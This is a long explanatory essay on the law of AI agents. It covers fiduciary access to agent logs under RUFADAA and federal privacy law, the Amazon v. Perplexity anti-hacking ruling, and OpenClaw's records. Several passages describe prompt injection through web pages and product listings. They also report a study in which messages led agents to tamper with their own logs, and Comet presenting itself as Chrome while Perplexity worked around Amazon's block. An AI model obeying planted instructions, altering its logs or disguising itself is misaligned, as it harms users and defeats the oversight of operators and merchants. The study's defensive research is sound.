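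The act covers executors and others who administer a dead person's estate, trustees, people who hold a power of attorney, and conservators. A court appoints a conservator, called a guardian in some states, to manage a living person's property. Relatives without one of these roles get no rights from the act. The act uses the word "agent" for the holder of a power of attorney, meaning someone with legal authority, which software can't have.

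### Whose instructions count

Maria may have left instructions about her accounts in several places, and the act ranks them. A choice she made in a company's online tool comes first, as long as the tool let her change it at any time. An online tool here means a setting, separate from the terms of service, where a user decides who may see her account later. If she didn't use one, her will, trust or power of attorney decides. The terms of service apply only if she left no instructions, and the act's default rules apply if the terms don't cover the matter.

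This order of priority applies regardless of when the user made each choice. If Maria used a company's tool in 2019 to keep everyone out of her account, then signed a power of attorney in 2025 that let her son read everything, the 2019 setting would override the power of attorney. The commission reasons that a choice about a particular account is the clearest sign of what the user wanted for it, which is sensible if the user remembers making that choice.

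Agents may also interfere with these tools. Google's Inactive Account Manager shares a user's data with people she has chosen once her account has been inactive for some months. Google judges inactivity partly by sign-ins, according to veda.ng, a personal website. An agent that kept signing in to Maria's account after her death might therefore prevent the tool from ever taking effect.

### Content and catalogue

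The act separates the content of communications from their catalogue, which lists the people Maria communicated with, their electronic addresses, and the dates and times. The catalogue would show that she emailed the roofer on 3 June, but most fiduciaries could read what she promised to pay him only if she had consented or a court agreed.

| Fiduciary | Catalogue and other digital records | Content of communications |
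|---|---|---|
| Executor | Yes, unless the user prohibited it or a court orders otherwise | Only if the user consented or a court directs it |
| Holder of a power of attorney | Yes, normally, even if the document gives only general authority | Only if the document expressly grants authority over content |
| Conservator | Yes, if the court order covers digital assets | Only if the court specifically allows it |
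| Trustee who opened the account | Yes | Yes |
| Trustee who took over an existing account | Yes | Only if the trust document includes consent |

The "other digital records" include photographs and account statements. They don't include the money or shares that a statement describes.

Companies can largely choose how to respond. They can give the fiduciary full or partial access to the account, or send a copy of the data. They needn't disclose anything the user deleted, even if they could recover it. They can also decline a request if sorting the data would be too burdensome, as in the commission's example of a request for "any email pertaining to financial matters".

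A considerate son would make exactly that request, since he needs the emails about money and has no business reading the rest. If the company declines, either side can go to court, which may order the company to disclose all the messages, none of them, or only those from certain dates. The result can be worse for Maria's privacy than a narrower search.

### The federal law and the Ajemian case

The distinction comes from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law. It prohibits companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications, with some exceptions. For example, a company may disclose a message to the recipient's agent, or with the "lawful consent" of the sender or recipient. It may give catalogue information to anyone except the government. Users can sue a company that knowingly breaks these rules.

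The Uniform Law Commission's first version of the act, in 2014, let executors read a user's messages unless the user had objected. NetChoice, a coalition that included Yahoo, Google and Facebook, opposed the bill on privacy grounds, and it failed in the state legislatures. The 2015 version made privacy the default, and the commission's *RUFADAA vs. UFADAA* describes it as the product of negotiations with the act's opponents. The official comments attribute the change to the federal law, but a Harvard Law Review note, *Ajemian v. Yahoo!, Inc* (2018), concludes that the real cause was political pressure.

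The case discussed in the note began after John Ajemian died in a bicycle accident in 2006 without a will. His brother and sister became administrators of his estate and asked Yahoo for his emails, first to tell his friends about the memorial service and later to find his assets. Yahoo gave them the senders, recipients and dates, but said federal law prohibited it from disclosing what the messages said. The siblings sued Yahoo in 2009.

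The highest court in Massachusetts ruled on the federal question in October 2017, in *Ajemian v. Yahoo!, Inc*. Justice Lenk (2017), writing for the court, rejected the argument that the siblings were John's agents, because an agent is under the control of the person he acts for and the siblings were under the control of the probate court. But she held that they could give lawful consent on his behalf. She reasoned that administrators already waive a dead person's attorney-client privilege, and that Congress had written "lawful consent" when it could have written "express consent".

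The ruling, which came eleven years after John's death, permitted Yahoo to disclose the emails but didn't require it to. In its terms of service, Yahoo claimed a right to delete an account's contents for any reason, and the court sent the case back to settle whether John had ever agreed to those terms. Chief Justice Ralph Gants would have ruled for the siblings at once.

*Ajemian* undermined the legal reason for the uniform act's default, but it didn't change the act in the states that had adopted it. The Harvard Law Review note gives reasons for and against access. Bills and bank statements that once came on paper may now exist only in an email account, and most Americans have no will in which to give consent. But an executor who collected someone's post saw only new letters, while an email account may contain years of searchable messages to doctors and lovers. I think the case for access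 is much stronger for a record of what an agent did with Maria's money than for her old correspondence, but the act has no separate rule for such a record.

The court's reasoning about agents may help Maria's son. She chose him and could have dismissed him while she had capacity, so he is her agent in the ordinary legal sense. Federal law might therefore let a company show him messages she received. He still couldn't demand them under the uniform act unless his power of attorney expressly covered the content of messages.

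### Are instructions to an AI "communications"?

If Maria's instructions to her agent are communications, the rules on content apply to them. As of mid-2026, *From Prompt to Production* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) identified no reported decision squarely on whether a one-to-one chat with a chatbot is an "electronic communication" under the federal law. It says courts would probably protect such chats, as they have protected private messages on social media.

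Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that both prompts and responses clearly qualify as electronic communications under that law. Courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though a computer is at the other end. She also cites a paper by the surveillance-law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the law's history that a communication doesn't need a second party. A federal agent relied on the same law when applying for a warrant for ChatGPT records, but Pfefferkorn concedes that he may have copied the wording from a template.

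SIFMA told the SEC the opposite, arguing that brokers needn't keep prompts because no human receives them. The two laws have different purposes, so courts and regulators could reach different answers without contradiction. Pfefferkorn's argument is persuasive for the privacy law, since Maria's instructions are as private as her emails.

The uniform act fits the rest of an agent's log less well. It defines content as something "sent or received by a user". Maria sends her instructions and receives the replies, but she doesn't write the tool call that places an order with her broker. She also doesn't send or receive the notes an agent keeps for itself, such as one recording that she has become forgetful. Read literally, the act would class those notes as other digital records, which her son could obtain with a general power of attorney, even though they might reveal more than the chats.

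Screenshots are even harder, because one may show an email that her son has no right to read in her mailbox. The federal definition covers "any transfer" of images or data, and her browser transferred the screenshot to the provider, so a cautious company would treat it as content. There appears to be no legal authority on tool calls, agents' notes or screenshots under either law.

The catalogue isn't much use for an AI account either. It identifies the people and companies a user communicated with, and in a chat with an agent the only one it can identify is the provider. Maria's son would learn that she used the service at 10.14 on a Tuesday, but not that she told the agent to sell anything.

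### What Maria's son could request

Suppose Maria has given her son a durable power of attorney, which remains valid after she loses capacity. It gives him general authority over her affairs but doesn't mention electronic communications. He wants to know whether she approved the $5,000 sale.

Maria's email company should give him the catalogue, which would show messages to the roofer and the adviser's firm. It wouldn't necessarily show whether she or her agent sent them. To read the messages, he would need express authority over their content.

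He could probably learn the most from the broker. Account statements and order records are digital records that he can obtain by default. The commission also notes in its comments that a bank isn't subject to the federal privacy law and may release its own correspondence with a customer, and the same reasoning should apply to a broker.

The agent's provider holds Maria's instructions and approvals. If these count as content, a general power of attorney isn't enough for its holder to obtain them, and he may get only account details, dates and perhaps the tool calls. Maria could have avoided this by adding a sentence to the power of attorney that gave him authority over the content of her electronic communications and named her AI accounts.

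The model act gives companies 60 days to comply with a valid request, though states can choose another period. A company may also refuse if it knows of any lawful access to the account after it received the request. The drafters may have been thinking of a user who can still log in herself, but Maria's agent may open her mailbox every morning. No authority appears to settle whether the agent's access would count.

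The act has few safeguards against a dishonest son who holds his mother's power of attorney. He must certify under penalty of perjury that the power is in effect, and he owes her duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. The company that holds her accounts may notify her of his request, but she may no longer understand the notice. The act does not require anyone to record what he reads.

If the agent runs on Maria's own computer, a fiduciary with authority over her belongings has a right to access the data stored on it. The restriction on content doesn't apply because it covers only communications held by companies that serve the public. Her son can therefore get access to a log on her computer more easily than to one in the cloud.

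When Maria dies, the power of attorney ends and her executor has to make the requests. The act gives no rights to people harmed by someone else's use of an AI system. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI over the conversations her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had with ChatGPT before he killed her and himself. The estate accuses the company of withholding the full chat history, according to Particle's *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*. Because the account was his, the act would let his executor, but not hers, request the chats.

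### Can her son keep the agent running?

The act gives fiduciaries access to records. The commission says in its comments that this access doesn't include authority to move money or sell securities, which must come from the power of attorney, a court order or other law. Maria's son may therefore have the authority to pay the roofer, but that doesn't settle whether he can use her AI agent to do it.

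The provider can refuse to let him into the account and send him a copy of her data instead. Even if it lets him in, her terms of service bind him, and he may not use his authority to "impersonate the user". The act doesn't specify how this ban applies to software that already signs in as Maria and writes emails in her name. If he told the agent to email the roofer as though she had written the message herself, he would probably break the rule. An email that said he was acting for her under a power of attorney should be fine.

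He would be safer opening his own account with an agent and connecting it only to services that accept his authority. If he used her login, he might have trouble proving that a suspicious payment wasn't his.

He may instead want to stop her agent. The act lets him ask the provider to close the account, and the provider again has 60 days to comply. A conservator can also ask for a suspension if there is good cause, but the act gives the holder of a power of attorney no express right to one. Closing the account may not revoke the agent's credentials at the broker, so he should contact the broker the same day. He should also request a copy of the log before the provider closes the account.

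Meanwhile, the agent may keep following old instructions. Suppose Maria told it to pay the roofer $500 a month. No statute or decision appears to settle whether such an instruction lapses when the user loses capacity. An older model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, could favour the roofer. According to The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?*, it recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even when no human reviews each step. The Act applies in 49 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. But it concerns how people form contracts electronically and doesn't address what happens when a party loses capacity.

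### Proposals for reform

The Uniform Law Commission doesn't appear to be working on AI agents or digital assets. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced seven committees, on subjects such as deed fraud and the ownership of pets after divorce, but none on either topic. An existing committee studies AI, but only how state governments use it. None of the four acts the Commission approved in July concerns AI, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

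Lawyers' guidance also focuses on older kinds of account. Carrington Coleman's *Texas Fiduciaries and Digital Assets* (2026) gives emails, cloud files, photos, social media, cryptocurrency, domain names and financial records as examples of what a fiduciary might want, with no AI account among them.

A US Senate bill, S. 4649, would change the federal law to let companies disclose communications to a subscriber or customer and to "their agents", according to PolicyRisk's summary. That could make it easier for a provider to give Maria's log to her son, whom she appointed herself. It might not help an executor, because under the reasoning in *Ajemian* someone a court appoints isn't the user's agent.

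## Amazon v. Perplexity: who is using the account when an agent acts

Maria's son may need records to find out what her agent did in her name. The operator of a website her agent visits may not even know whether it is dealing with Maria, her agent or the company behind the agent. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided this question in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the main US anti-hacking law to AI agents. It held that the user was the one accessing Amazon, mostly because of the route the data took between three sets of computers.

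### How Comet's assistant reaches Amazon

Suppose Maria uses Comet to buy a tarpaulin on Amazon, to keep the rain out until the roofer comes. The best technical description of what happens next is in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. Comet consists of an ordinary web browser on Maria's computer, an agent called the Assistant that works inside the browser, and AI models on Perplexity's servers. The purchase goes like this:

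1. Maria tells the Assistant what she wants.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her instructions.
4. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. The Assistant clicks the button in Maria's browser, and the browser contacts Amazon again.

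Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Maria's password and login cookie stay on her computer. The cookie is a string of characters that lets Amazon recognise her on later visits. But the Assistant can read any page it opens, including her past orders, and may send Perplexity what it finds. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges thought this description matched what both companies had told them.

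### Amazon's complaint and the March injunction

The two companies had argued about agents before Comet existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms. It launched Comet in July 2025. According to the complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against the agent on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round it. Amazon sued on 4 November.

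Amazon's main complaint was that Comet didn't identify itself. Browsers send a short text called a user-agent string with each request to identify themselves, and Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site. An agent that logged in to a customer's account as "Chrome" therefore broke both rules.

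Amazon also said Comet put its customers at risk. A criminal can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may mistake them for the user's own. Kaba added in the letter that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. EFF answered that passwords never reach Perplexity. Both statements can be true, because a company's terms can allow it to collect more than its software does. Kaba also complained that customers got a worse shopping experience, because the agent might miss the best price or fail to offer to add an item to an existing delivery.

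Perplexity called the lawsuit a threat to user choice and said Amazon didn't believe in people's right to have an assistant, Customer Experience Dive reported. Perplexity later told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking that allows both criminal penalties and private lawsuits. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond the access it had, and thereby obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California law that defines access more broadly.

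On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit continues. She found that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about a company that displayed people's accounts from several social networks on one page. Its users had agreed to this, but the court held that their consent was no longer enough once Facebook told the company to stay out.

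Chesney's order required Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon and destroy all the customer data they had obtained there, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). The data might have included screenshots a customer would need to show what the agent had seen. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

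### Why the appeals court lifted the ban

The Ninth Circuit's three judges started from the word "access", which the Supreme Court had interpreted in 2021 as entering a computer system or part of one. They found that Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's, and they rejected the idea that Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to get in. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes their conclusion that "[i]t is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself couldn't be accessing Amazon, because the law punishes "whoever" gains access, and that means a person or a company.

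The judges said *Power Ventures* was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Ropes & Gray points out that the earlier court had assumed the company was accessing Facebook and focused on whether it had permission. The judges found a closer comparison in a case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's Assistant does more than that extension did, but neither Perplexity's servers nor the extension maker's contacted the website.

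The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that if Perplexity was breaking in, its customers might be guilty of helping. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges. Its expert couldn't fully reproduce the security risks Amazon alleged, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue*, and the judges thought the possibility of an agent choosing the wrong product was too abstract.

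The ruling's weakness is that Perplexity has more control over the Assistant than the data path suggests. At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that if you "sever the connection" to Perplexity, the shopping stops, so the user can't be the only one accessing the store. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the technology blog Educated Guesswork, replies that the shopping depends on that connection only because of how Perplexity built the agent. Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer so that the agent worked without a connection to Perplexity, though Amazon would presumably object to that just as much.

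But the same post gives an example that counts against the court's approach, in which a company uses its customers' browsers to send requests that none of them asked for. All the traffic would come from the customers' computers, but the company would decide where it went. There is no evidence that Perplexity does this. The example shows that a better test would depend on who chose each step, but a court could apply that test only with a reliable log of the instructions.

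### What the court left undecided

The ruling decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence so far. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for interfering with Amazon's business. They also didn't decide whether Comet should have identified itself, because that no longer mattered once they found that Perplexity wasn't the one accessing the site.

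They also didn't have to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when a website objects. *Power Ventures* is still good law on that point for companies that do access the site themselves.

According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which could be an effective remedy. LinkedIn lost an appeal against hiQ, a company that copied its public profiles, under the same anti-hacking law. But Ropes & Gray notes that LinkedIn later won on its contract claim, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

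Maria has agreed to Amazon's terms, so Amazon could close her account or, in theory, sue her. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could also bring anti-hacking claims against users, now that the court has held that they are the ones accessing the site. Such a claim seems unlikely to succeed against a customer with a valid account, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people who are allowed into a system don't break anti-hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who kept sending an agent in after Amazon had closed her account would be in a worse position.

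On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the decision, arguing that it had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents may enter, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit now returns to Chesney, who doesn't appear to have issued a further ruling by early December.

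### Would an agent in the cloud get the same result?

Many agents use a browser that runs on the provider's servers rather than the customer's computer, as OpenAI's cloud browser for ChatGPT does. If Maria bought her tarpaulin that way, the provider's server would request Amazon's pages, hold her login cookie and click "buy", even if her own computer were off.

The provider would then be communicating directly with Amazon, which the Ninth Circuit found Perplexity was not doing. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* concludes that agents that don't relay their traffic through the user's computer carry more legal risk. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use.

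The provider could still argue that Maria is the one accessing Amazon. She gave the same instruction and used the same account, and only the location of the browser has changed. Goldman compares the Perplexity case with one about Cablevision, a cable company that recorded television programmes on its own equipment when customers pressed a button. The court held that the customers made the recordings. The rule of lenity would also help the provider.

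Amazon would reply that the anti-hacking law applies to companies as well as individuals, and that a company whose own machine logs in to Amazon has entered Amazon's system, whoever asked it to. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning doesn't limit access to one party at a time. Amazon's argument is the stronger one, at least in the Ninth Circuit, because *Power Ventures* also involved a company acting with its users' permission. If a court accepted Amazon's argument, the provider would need Amazon's authorization to enter Maria's account, and wouldn't have it after a letter like Kaba's. Under the *hiQ* decision, visiting pages that anyone can view without logging in probably wouldn't violate the anti-hacking law.

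The answer is even clearer for Perplexity's 2024 service, which placed orders through Perplexity's own Amazon accounts. A court could hardly find that the customer was using those accounts.

Robinhood invites customers to connect their agents, so a cloud agent that places Maria's trade there has the broker's permission as well as hers. The data path decides the case only when the website's operator objects, and Maria may not know which kind of agent she is using.

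### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Merchants have good reasons to want to know when an agent is shopping. If a hidden instruction in a product listing makes Maria's agent order ten gift cards, a store that knows an agent is present can hold the order until she confirms it. The store may also need to know who placed an order when a customer disputes it or wants to return the goods. Another reason is advertising, which earned Amazon $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. PPC Land reports that the company must spend money filtering out clicks that don't come from people.

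Amazon told the court that agents that act in private accounts should identify themselves as agents, and that other browsers with agents already use distinct identifiers. On this view, an agent that identifies itself as Chrome deceives the store even if the customer knows exactly what the agent is doing.

Browsers copy each other's user-agent strings because websites have long used the string to switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, often by mistake. Educated Guesswork points out that Chrome's string also contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", and that the browser Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's string unchanged. This explains why a new browser would copy Chrome, but it is a weak justification for continuing after a store has asked the agent to identify itself.

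Users and developers mainly fear that sites will block agents that identify themselves. They have reason to, since Amazon blocked Comet's agent soon after noticing it. Kaba's letter demanded that Comet identify itself and that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon then decided about agents. A store could also discriminate against agents without blocking them, for example by showing them higher prices or fewer products.

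EFF warns that if websites can veto the software people use, they will use that power against competitors. In 2020, Facebook threatened the developers of a small browser that changed how Facebook's pages looked. EFF says the same reasoning could let a website forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people rely on. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because sellers pay it to put their products at the top of its search results, and an agent can ignore that placement.

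Stores have a much stronger case for knowing that an agent is present than for blocking it. A rule could require agents to identify themselves before they buy something or change an account, and forbid stores from blocking them or charging more without a security reason. Stores would get the information they need to investigate fraud, and users would keep their choice of software. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a store that wanted to exclude a competitor's agent could usually find a security reason. It would also need a label that is harder to fake than the user-agent string, which any software can copy.

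### Who could prove which clicks were Maria's?

Suppose six tarpaulins arrive instead of one. Maria says she asked for one, and Amazon says her account ordered six. The evidence is spread across three places.

| Who holds the records | What they could contain | What they would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, on her computer | The pages her browser opened, and perhaps her chat with the Assistant | Whether she or the Assistant clicked on each page |
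| Perplexity | Her request, the screenshots it received and the instructions it sent back | Anything she did in the browser without the Assistant |
| Amazon | Her account, the pages it served, the order and the time | Her request, and who or what clicked |

Amazon can't reliably tell Maria's clicks from her agent's. Both come from the same computer, with the same login cookie and browser name. Amazon detected Comet in August 2025, and its employees spent many hours building tools to do it again, so it can sometimes recognise an agent. But recognising that a browser often behaves like an agent doesn't prove whether Maria or her agent changed one to six.

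Even a user-agent string that accurately identified Comet might not show whether Maria or the Assistant was using the account, because Comet is also an ordinary browser and Maria can click on things herself while the Assistant waits. To distinguish them, the browser would have to mark each request that the Assistant caused.

The best evidence is therefore Perplexity's record of the instructions it sent. If it sent an instruction to change the quantity two seconds before Amazon recorded the change, the agent almost certainly made the change. If its log contains no such instruction, either Maria changed the quantity herself or the log is incomplete, and Perplexity has an interest in saying that Maria did it. Comparing the logs would also require clocks that agree to within a second or two.

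Getting that record could be difficult. The ruling makes Maria responsible for the access, but Perplexity wouldn't be a party to a lawsuit between her and Amazon. She would have to produce records within her "possession, custody, or control". ComplexDiscovery explains that this probably includes a chat history she can export, but that the answer is less clear for the provider's internal records, on which courts apply different tests. Amazon could subpoena Perplexity, but the Stored Communications Act may prevent it from handing over the content of her conversations without her consent. Maria should write to Perplexity as soon as the parcel arrives, because her dispute with Amazon doesn't suspend Perplexity's schedule for deleting screenshots.

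With a cloud agent, the provider would hold nearly all the evidence, including the record of clicks, and Maria's computer would hold very little. Amazon could spot the agent more easily, because the requests would come from a data centre instead of her home. So running the agent on the user's computer, which best protects a provider from Amazon's anti-hacking claims, also leaves Amazon with the least informative log.

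It also affects who can stop the agent. Perplexity can stop the Assistant by no longer sending it instructions, and Maria can close the browser. Amazon can suspend her account, but if it can't tell Maria from her agent, it will lock them both out.

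## A personal agent that works through the user's own messaging accounts

Perplexity holds the best record of what Comet's Assistant did. If Maria used OpenClaw instead, she could hold most of the record of her agent's actions herself. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It came out in November 2025 and quickly became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users can extend it with skills, add-ons that describe how to do a task and sometimes include their own programs.

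### From Maria's message to the reply

Suppose OpenClaw runs on a laptop in Maria's home and can use her WhatsApp account and calendar. From her phone, she sends herself the message "Tell the roofer Thursday is fine and put it in my calendar." The part of OpenClaw that handles messages is the gateway. According to OpenClaw's *WhatsApp* page, it joins her account as a linked device, much as WhatsApp on a desktop computer does. The errand then goes like this:

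1. The gateway receives the message and checks whether the sender may instruct the agent. By default it accepts Maria's messages to herself, but strangers need her approval.
2. OpenClaw combines her request with its standing instructions, the conversation so far, its notes about her and a list of available tools. It sends all of this to an AI model, which may run on a provider's servers or on her own computer.
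3. The model answers with a tool call that adds the appointment. OpenClaw carries it out and sends the model the result.
4. The model makes another tool call, which sends the roofer a message from Maria's account.
5. The model indicates that it has finished, and the gateway sends Maria a reply.

| Step | What OpenClaw records by default | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's message arrives | Its text | Transcript |
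| OpenClaw consults the model | The model's answers | Transcript |
| | Errors and delays, usually without the prompt | Daily log file |
| A tool runs | The call and its result | Transcript |
| | The tool's name, the time and the outcome | Audit ledger |
| Maria approves an action, if OpenClaw asks her to | Whether she allowed it, with a reason code | Approval record |
| The agent replies | The text of the reply | Transcript |

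All these files are on the laptop, normally in a folder called .openclaw. The transcript is the fullest record, and each agent's transcripts are in a separate database (OpenClaw, *Session state on disk*). The daily log files last only 24 hours (OpenClaw, *Logging*).

The audit ledger keeps entries for 30 days, up to 100,000, and leaves out all content. It would show that a payment tool ran, but not whom it paid or how much. It lists messages only if Maria turns that setting on. OpenClaw's *Audit history* warns that "Absence of a row proves nothing", since a crash can lose entries and some add-ons send messages by routes the ledger doesn't cover. The approval receipts, as OpenClaw's *Audit records* describes them, give the outcome and the reason for it but not the command, so Maria would need the transcript to find out what she had approved.

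Maria can edit or delete any of these files, and any program that runs with her permissions, including a skill she has installed, generally can too. OpenClaw's *Secrets and storage* says that any program or user with access to the files can read the transcripts, and recommends running agents under a separate user account or on a separate computer for stronger isolation. OpenClaw itself only adds entries to a transcript, but another program could still open the database and change old ones.

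### How well the logs withstand tampering

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with how an operating system protects its logs. An ordinary program can have the system record an event, but it can't rewrite existing records. In agents like OpenClaw, the model, the tools and the software that manages them mostly share the same permissions, so a tool may be able to erase the evidence of what it did.

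The researchers tested OpenClaw and three similar agents: IronClaw, which is designed primarily for security; Nanobot, which has very little code; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's version, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. They reset each agent to the same state before every test and monitored it from the operating system, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own reports. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

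Someone who could message the agent was able to get its logs altered in OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not in Nanobot. OpenClaw was vulnerable to all 16 attacks in the study and IronClaw to seven. The researchers retested OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other AI models. Log tampering still worked on IronClaw with all three and on OpenClaw with two, so switching to a better model isn't a dependable fix.

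These tests show what is possible but don't measure how often it happens, and they used a version of OpenClaw from April 2026. According to OpenClaw's security guidance, the software isn't meant to protect people who share an agent but don't trust each other. That is reasonable if Maria is the only person using her agent. But if she lets the roofer message it directly to arrange dates, he might be able to change her record of what they agreed.

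Pirch and colleagues propose that only the agent's core software should be able to write to the logs, and that the storage should either accept only new entries or make later changes detectable. Because logs contain private data, they also propose recording selectively and limiting who can read the logs. These measures would protect the logs from the agent and its skills, but much less from Maria, who controls the laptop.

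OpenClaw's security record gives some idea of how much this protection matters. By late April 2026, five months after its release, researchers had catalogued more than 100 vulnerabilities in it, including 5 critical and 41 high-severity ones. The total partly reflects the scrutiny that popular open-source software attracts. Malicious skills are more worrying, because users install them willingly. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of them.

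One of the vulnerabilities let other users of the same computer read the transcripts in versions before 2026.2.17, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. Maria lives with nobody who would want to read hers, but the flaw may matter more to people who share a family computer.

### What encryption still protects

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so the sender's device scrambles each message and only the devices in the conversation can unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers deliver the message, but neither WhatsApp nor someone who intercepts the internet traffic can read it. This is still true of the roofer's messages when Maria uses OpenClaw, because her laptop is one of the devices in the conversation.

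The encryption protects a message only until it arrives. OpenClaw then puts the readable text in the transcript and, if the agent handles the message, in the prompt for the model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the prompt travels over an encrypted connection, but the provider can read it. A court might later order the provider to hand over whatever it kept. Maria can avoid sending the text to a provider by using a model on her own computer, but that model would probably be less capable, and the transcript would still be on the laptop.

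Deleting a message may not remove it either. If the roofer deletes a message he sent, or had set it to disappear after a week, WhatsApp can remove it from both phones, but the copy in OpenClaw's transcript would probably remain.

### What the other people can know or refuse

The roofer may not know that he is dealing with software. The agent writes from Maria's number, and WhatsApp shows him that she is typing. By default, OpenClaw also sends read receipts for the messages it accepts, so he may believe Maria has read a message she has never seen. Maria can configure a prefix that identifies the agent's replies, but OpenClaw appears to add one automatically only in the mode for people who message themselves.

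In a group chat where Maria allows the agent, it normally replies only when someone mentions it. OpenClaw then also gives the model up to 50 earlier messages from the group that it hasn't yet processed. If Maria's street has a WhatsApp group and she asks the agent there to recommend a plumber, the model may receive a message that a neighbour posted that morning about her divorce. Maria, not the neighbour, controls this limit and can set it to zero.

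The neighbour can ask Maria to switch the agent off, or she can leave the group or stop writing anything private in it. In the UK, she probably can't demand a copy of the transcript from Maria because of the household exemption. She could ask the model's provider for her data, but only if she knew which provider it was, and the provider might struggle to find her data in another person's prompts.

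Giving the agent its own phone number, under a name that identifies it as an agent, would solve much of this. People could decide what to tell it, and it would have no access to the chats on Maria's own number. But it could no longer answer messages for her there, which may be the main reason she wanted it.

### Whether the messaging companies allow it

A separate number also reduces the risk that WhatsApp will lock Maria out of her own account. WhatsApp's terms for personal accounts have long prohibited automated messaging, although it is unclear how strictly the company would apply this to someone whose agent sends a few messages a day. OpenClaw connects through Baileys, independent software that imitates WhatsApp's web version.

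Nous Research, which develops a similar agent called Hermes, tells its users that such connections carry a small risk of account restrictions. It recommends using a dedicated number and advises against sending automated messages to people who haven't written first. An agent that contacted five new roofers for quotes would go against that advice. Nous Research also warns that when WhatsApp updates its web version, the agent may stop working until the developers adapt to the change. Such an update can cut off Maria's agent even if WhatsApp doesn't know she has one.

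Telegram has an official interface for bots and labels their accounts, so people can see when they are writing to a bot. But chats with bots aren't end-to-end encrypted, so Telegram can read them. Maria therefore has to choose between an app that openly accepts agents and one that can't read her messages.

### What the security agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), a guide to using AI agents. They wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies. Maria could follow some of it even though she has no IT department.

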